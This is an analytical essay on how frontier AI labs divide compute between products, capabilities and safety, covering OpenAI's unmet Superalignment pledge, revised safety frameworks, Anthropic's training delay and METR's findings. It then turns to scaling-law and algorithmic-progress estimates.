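Better agents can give a lab a commercial advantage by speeding up its research. If two labs start level and one does research 50% faster because its agents are better, after a year it will be ahead by six months of work at the slower lab's pace. It can then use its newer model to speed up research again. The slower lab would have to sell an older model at a lower price or find customers who don't need the newest one.

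Recent sales figures suggest that customers notice when a lab's models fall behind its competitors'. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 45% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to a period when the quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to competitors', including OpenAI's. Customers' concerns about data retention and a seasonal dip may also have contributed. Even so, a lab whose growth fell this quickly would be reluctant to let a rival automate research first.

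The plan is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive wants a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next large training run anyway. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about losing to rivals may be somewhat exaggerated. But Anthropic also presented closing the loop as its plan, which is more than a legal precaution. The prospectus contains the most direct statement from any of these labs that competition for customers is a reason to pursue a particular kind of research.

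### A lab without products

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to escape product pressures. The company plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, its only intended product. SSI says this frees it from "product cycles" and insulates its work from short-term commercial pressure. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so it isn't a pure safety lab.

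Investors gave SSI $1 billion for this in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Gross left in June 2025 and joined Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and, in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), told investors that SSI had "the compute" and the team it needed.

Later that year he explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why a few billion dollars might be enough. He said larger labs spend much of their compute on serving customers and many of their researchers work on product features, so the gap in what remains for research is smaller than it looks. He was partly right, since OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, not vastly more than SSI had raised. But Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and even half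 of that is more than SSI had raised in its first two years.

By July 2026 SSI wanted more chips. Nvidia (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and that access to Nvidia's newest systems would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever said his team had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia didn't disclose the amount, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict. If that is right, most of the money SSI has raised came from Nvidia, a chip supplier.

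SSI has no customers, but it may still be under pressure to release something. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pushing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, though it named no source. One investor, Gavin Baker, predicted that SSI would release its first model within days, but by November 14 it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch (2026).

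SSI, a lab of about fifty people, has paid for more than two years of research without selling anything. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether this has improved the research, though Nvidia's engineers may know, because the company got a rare look at SSI's work before investing. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, since it stands to sell SSI many chips.

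## Safety commitments and what became of them

A safety team that asks for more chips usually has to rely on what the company's leaders have promised, while a product team can point to its revenue. Since 2023, the labs have made several safety promises specific enough to compare with what happened next.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Existing methods relied on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI didn't expect those methods to work once the answers became too difficult to judge. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to expand its work.

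In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" on aligning superintelligent AI. The 20% was therefore a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding later purchases. The schedule was much less clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a person familiar with the Superalignment team who said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

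Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its total then tripled every year, about as fast as Josh You of Epoch AI estimates its compute spending has grown. The promised chips would make up these shares of all its chips:

| Year | If the pledge meant 20,000 chips throughout | If it meant 5,000 chips throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
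| 2026 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even under the generous reading of its promise, OpenAI could have kept it in full and still have been devoting less than 1% of its compute to the problem by 2026.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. Its chips came from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, put the team's share at around 1% to 2% and said it was on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

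That share would fit the loosest reading of the pledge, in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year. OpenAI could also argue that it pledged the compute to a problem rather than to one team, since the announcement said many teams would contribute. But there is no public sign that other teams received the missing compute, and a company planning to provide most of it in the fourth year had little reason to keep refusing small requests in the first. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

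The team lasted ten months. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and he never went back to work after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said his absence left the team with no one influential enough to argue for its chips. Five of them said the chip shortage got worse afterward, while another said it had been bad from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever formally left, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so people that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

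OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. In their public reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. That strategy is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

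After US senators asked about the number that summer, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the same promise, but the purpose had changed from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. That could include content filters for ChatGPT or, on a broad definition, instruction training. OpenAI might well meet the new commitment without doing any of the research it had described in 2023.

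### Later changes to safety teams

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment research from Leike, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by then. Miles Brundage resigned in October, and OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team he had advised. The team had studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI.

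OpenAI had created another group, Mission Alignment, a month earlier to promote the company's stated mission among its staff and the public. Platformer reported that OpenAI closed the group in February 2026, moved its handful of members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as routine reorganization. Meta had similarly split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of the members to work on generative AI.

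A lab can close a team without ending its research. OpenAI still has several safety teams, and a safety researcher who works alongside the people training the next model may have more influence on it than one in a separate department. But that researcher also has to meet the model's release date, and outsiders lose a named group with a published goal, which was the one thing they could easily follow. OpenAI also lost senior people whose main job was to argue for long-term safety. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is broad enough to describe almost any allocation of its research.

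### Safety frameworks and the duty to stop

A safety framework is a company's written policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The company picks some harmful abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models during training and before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. If they aren't ready, it must hold the model back or stop developing it.

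METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Twelve companies had published such policies by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

OpenAI's framework shows the difference between halting a model's release and halting its development. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may continue to develop such a model under suitable security, but must reduce the risk enough before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

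A commitment to halt development affects a lab's research more than a commitment to halt deployment. A lab that only delays a release can still use the model internally to write code and run experiments, so its capability research slows little. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. All five large American labs had conditions for halting deployment, and all but xAI (now SpaceXAI) had conditions for halting development.

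Two revisions have since made these duties depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

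Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. The version it adopted in February 2026 dropped that commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take. *Time* reported that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

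Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a careful lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the old policy was useful largely because it kept the company from weighing that risk under pressure. Labs are rarely far ahead of one another, so the people deciding whether to delay can nearly always find a competitor close enough to worry about.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This makes their promises legally binding, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the state can't enforce a duty to stop once the developer has removed it.

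Even a strict framework depends on someone deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed the parts about AI automating AI research. METR (2026) found in May that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of problems such as the sample size and how the questions were framed.

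The disagreement over the next report was narrower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outside reader of the public report would have had no good way of knowing this, whereas METR had also seen a private version and a lot of other internal data.

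### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

Nine months after it gave up the duty to pause, Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in the second of his essays on slowing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph in which he says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

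Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these steps would gain by comparing the dates of certain milestones with and without each step, using a model in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

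| Step | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

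The figure is small mainly because of what Lifland calls the software overhang. Research continues during the delay and can use the chips reserved for the training run, so the finished model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. That improvement would make up for most of the lost time.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Four models in a row would add 56 days of delay if research stopped completely during each wait. The actual delay would be shorter because, as Gould and Bostock point out, the lab carries on with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

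Both sets of results depend on the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also depend on the wait staying in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research, whereas Anthropic has called its 14-day wait an experiment. Lifland assumes that the longer wait covers every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could probably release a series of modest updates to its own researchers without waiting.

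The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, but it called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and the 14-day wait "non-negligible". None of these estimates is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain; Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year.

The six-week training delay would bring real gains if Anthropic used it to make a model much harder to steal, or to fix a flaw in its alignment training before training the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later. Amodei didn't offer the delay mainly to gain calendar time. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own code to protect its models, and plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. By Bloomberg's March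 figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had only about 170 safety staff, so the transfer could change Anthropic's research portfolio more than the delay does. The transfer would also take longer to undo than the delay.

### Anthropic's faster progress

Three weeks before the essay, METR published evidence that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited METR to investigate. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal test results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

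METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance explains about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report that METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

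The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. The evidence comes mostly from well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's models may have improved less at work that has no exact standard for a good result.

The training delay looks very different at each end of the range. The table shows how long Anthropic would need to make the progress that used to take a year.

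| Pace compared with before | Time for a former year's progress | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 332 days | 33 days |
| 1.4 times | 261 days | 104 days |
| 2 times | 183 days | 182 days |

If a six-week delay held up all progress for all 42 days, it would more than cancel a year's acceleration at the lowest estimate, but it would cancel less than a quarter of it at METR's main estimate. If it held up progress for 2 to 3 days, as Lifland estimates, it would hardly matter at any of these estimates of acceleration.

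If METR is right that progress sped up because AI was helping researchers, and not because training runs were growing faster, then Anthropic's delay of one large run does not address the main cause. Its 14-day wait addresses that cause directly, but only for a short time.

METR's results show that by the time Amodei called for a slowdown in September, his own company, Anthropic, was moving considerably faster than outsiders could have learned from its published risk report. They don't show that Anthropic broke its word, because the investigation ended before the announced delay and most of the year it covered came before Amodei's call.

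### Which promises outsiders could check

People outside a lab can check promises about the text of its policies, which is public, but only the lab has the records needed to check promises about chip allocation or internal use of its models.

| Promise | What outsiders could see | What they would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | The team's closure, and later the accounts of former staff | A clear base and schedule, and records of chip use |
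| Safety frameworks | The text and each revision | Test results, and access to the models |
| Anthropic's training delay | Eventually, the date of the next release | Logs of large training jobs, and earlier plans for the run |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Almost nothing | Records of which models researchers and their agents used |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Their published findings | The evidence Anthropic removed |

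Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the training delay was just part of Anthropic's normal cycle, since the company might have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next weeks on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. That offers some protection, but employees can only expose what they know about, and the staff who spoke to Kahn in 2024 did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares.

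An evaluator with access to Anthropic's job records could answer Archimedes fairly easily by finding out what the company had planned to train in November and what it used the chips for instead. Amodei says outside evaluators have already begun work inside the company. He describes all the November steps as voluntary measures that Anthropic hopes to formalize. OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, and outsiders have the same difficulty checking this.

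METR's investigation shows both the value and the limits of access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Because of those cuts, readers have to trust METR on the central estimate, which is still considerably better than having to trust Anthropic. METR takes no payment for such work, though labs have given it free use of their models.

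The training delay will be harder to judge in January unless Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standard that the next run has to meet. Without that standard, even an evaluator who can see every job on the company's chips could confirm only that the run started late.

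## Experiments comparing larger training runs with better methods

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so better methods probably explain most of it. A lab can improve its next model with a larger training run, or with a method that produces a better model from a run of the same size. Researchers compare the two by working out how much compute a new method saves.

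### How loss depends on parameters and data

A pretrained model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, researchers take the probability the model gave the token that came next, calculate its negative logarithm, and average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 2.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law to several hundred training runs:

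L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these extra losses are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

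Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the curve in 2024 and got roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters (N) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 5.9×10^23 for Chinchilla. The table shows the loss the refitted curve predicts for Chinchilla and for two ways of using 100 times as much compute.

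| Training run | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.976 |
| 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens | 0.036 | 0.032 | 1.889 |
| 100 times the parameters, same tokens | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.911 |

With the balanced increase, which uses 100 times the compute, the geometric average probability of the correct token rises from about 13.9% to 15.1%. A small drop in loss can still come with a large gain in ability. Using all the extra compute for parameters works less well, because the shortage of data soon accounts for most of the loss that the lab could still remove.

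### Testing ideas on small models

A lab can't try every idea in a final training run, so it tests ideas on small models and extrapolates. To test a new kind of layer, for example, it might train models with the old and new layers at four sizes, using 1/1,000, 1/300, 1/100 and 1/30 of the compute planned for the final run. At each size, it retunes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. The lab then plots loss against compute, fits a curve to each set of models, and extends both curves to the compute planned for the final run.

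The four runs with the new layer use about 4.8% of the final run's compute, so the lab could test about 20 ideas with the compute needed for one final run. If it skipped the largest size, it could test about 70, but it would have to extrapolate 100-fold instead of 30-fold.

Extrapolation goes wrong when an idea starts well but improves more slowly with compute. The numbers in the made-up example below are the amount by which the loss exceeds E.

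| Compute | Old method | New idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 operations | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10^20 operations | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 10^21 operations | 0.64 | 0.65 |

A lab that stopped its experiments at 10^19 operations could mistakenly adopt a method that helps only small models. For example, building in a rule of grammar could help a small model, but a large model would learn the rule from the text anyway.

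One mistake of this sort concerned the scaling laws themselves. In 2020 a group that included the future Anthropic founders Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei advised developers to increase parameters much faster than data. Hoffmann's group later found that the two should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced the error to the small size of the 2020 group's models, some uncounted parameters, and a training setting kept the same at every size. The two approaches are about equally efficient at the sizes the 2020 group tested, so its experiments could hardly have revealed the difference. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the compute levels of 2023, a developer following the 2020 advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the later advice.

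Small tests can also lead a lab to reject a good idea. Some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. Others need careful tuning before they work. Researchers long considered the training algorithm SGD much worse than its successor, Adam, for training transformers, until one group found settings that nearly closed the gap. A few ideas can't be tested cheaply because they concern the hardware. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of better ways to divide a job among chips, which may not need a complete training run but need a great many chips at once.

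### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express the value of a method as its compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute the old method would need to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method needs 6×10^24 operations and the new one needs 2×10^24, the gain is 3. Adopting the new method then improves performance as much as tripling the compute used with the old one.

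The measured gain from better methods can depend on the size of the training run used for the comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. From its scaling curves, the company calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 3.3. The company could instead make the comparison at the 2025 scale, using the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The first figure is higher because the new methods help more in the larger run.

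### Estimates of yearly gains

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Single benchmarks measure this poorly because models reach the top score within a year or two. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one capability scale. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and the strongest version of GPT-5 scores 2.65.

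They then assumed that capability depends on training compute, F, in the following way:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the improvement that a model gets from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To estimate k, Ho's group needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. The group found enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

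The result changes a lot with the choice of family:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

Ho's group trusted the Llama 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to drop it. With so few model families, "sixfold" is best read as "several times". The group also assumed that the gain is the same for small and large training runs because it didn't have the data to check.

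By their figures, capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 of that even if training runs hadn't grown. That is slightly more than half, but the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so their share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

Other estimates vary even more, from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but they don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute later developers need to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A lab trying to advance the frontier should expect a smaller gain from its own research because, unlike developers who are catching up, it doesn't know what is possible and can't train on a stronger model's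 outputs.

### Where past gains came from

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments to find out which inventions were responsible. In these experiments, researchers remove one improvement from a model, retrain it, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss.

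Most of the improvements that researchers removed from a small transformer had saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, predicted that a model with all the improvements would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The model was only 7.9 times as efficient because the savings overlapped. A research manager who combines the results of separate experiments this way would also expect too much.

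The group then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the other design at a fairly high loss, which small runs can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. The group extended the curves to the compute levels of 2017 and estimated an advantage of about 77 times. Most of the smaller improvements gave about the same benefit at every size it tested.

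For the compute levels of 2023, they put the total gain at about 3,360 times:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer with the 2020 scaling advice | 352 times |
| Hoffmann's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |

The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains that multiply can be added. Progress therefore came mostly from these two changes, which became much more valuable as labs bought more compute, rather than from many small inventions. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, methods may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, less than chips did.

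These are long extrapolations, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the gain when the group changed the key difference between the curves by 25% in either direction, but the multipliers could be quite inaccurate. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. Better data, which they didn't test, may explain some of the gap. They also left out reinforcement learning, where much of the progress since 2023 has occurred.

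The findings still mean that a yearly rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. In one calculation, a series of ever-larger transformers of one modern type appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because it stays exactly twice as efficient as they are. A lab's measured efficiency could therefore rise every year simply because its training runs were growing.

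Davidson thinks this matters much less for the figures that labs calculate themselves, since the labs probably compare each model with one from a few months earlier. Training runs don't grow much in that time. He is probably right about comparisons over such short periods, though he had to guess how labs make them.

Labs with more compute should benefit more from methods that work best at large scale, and they can also afford the larger tests needed to discover them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses these advantages to explain why OpenAI and Google developed so many of the most important methods. Smaller labs have more reason to gamble on unusual designs that could save a lot of compute, because a failed run costs them less.

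### Better models from smaller runs

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, including coding, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new ways of using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut pretraining compute by about 90% without losing performance. As a rough illustration, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on further training.

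Better methods let OpenAI make GPT-5's final training run smaller, but finding and testing them took a larger research budget. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Anthropic disclosed something similar on December 4, 2026. Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish said some took far fewer and outsiders had generally guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed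 out that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges for chip prices and utilization, 10^26 operations cost about $250 million, or more if reinforcement learning takes up much of the run. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about that much on compute and infrastructure every two or three days. Its training runs have also stayed smaller than it once seemed to expect. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

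Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, and "most" leaves room for its largest ones to have used more. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks they probably did. The company may also like to be known for its efficiency. But it has proposed that laws on large AI developers apply from 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, even though McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so it is less likely to be understating its compute to avoid regulation.

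Kaplan's comparisons of individual models show how much capability can change after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

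Some of this progress is a form of scaling. Reinforcement learning gave labs a new way to use compute, and they have quickly increased the amount they use for it. When a method helps mainly by making more training worthwhile, its effect is hard to separate from that of a larger run.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Measures of the models' capabilities have not accelerated nearly as much, and researchers don't agree on why. The loss alone can't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from methods or data.

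### Whether researchers can replace compute

If better methods matter so much, a lab might be able to make faster progress by adding researchers, or AI agents that do research, without buying more chips. Optimists think more researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that labs eventually have to test ideas at large scale, which takes the same number of chips however skilled the researchers are.

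Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used a standard formula from economics for combining two resources:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the researchers' labor and γ is the weight given to compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one resource can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes if labor increases while compute stays the same, with γ set at 0.5 for illustration.

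| σ | Twice the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times the effort | 330 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No change | No change |

The value of σ matters fairly little to a lab that doubles its staff, unless σ is close to zero, but it matters enormously to a lab that could run a thousand AI researchers for each human one.

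Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how far labs shifted from researchers to chips as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their estimate was 2.58, which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

They then measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, instead of by the number of operations. If a lab has ten times as much research compute but its final training runs are also ten times as large, it can run no more experiments at close to full size than before. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which makes no sense in the model but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this measure, adding researchers doesn't help without more compute.

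The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

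Gundlach's results support the sceptics to some extent, since the most valuable past methods would have looked much less impressive in small tests. But if Anthropic's final runs are still mostly below 10^26 operations while its compute spending quadruples each year, it can more easily afford near-frontier experiments. If half of its $10 billion in quarterly compute spending goes to R&D, that would pay for about 20 runs of 10^26 operations each quarter. Anthropic may therefore be less short of compute for large experiments now than the labs in Whitfill and Wu's data were.

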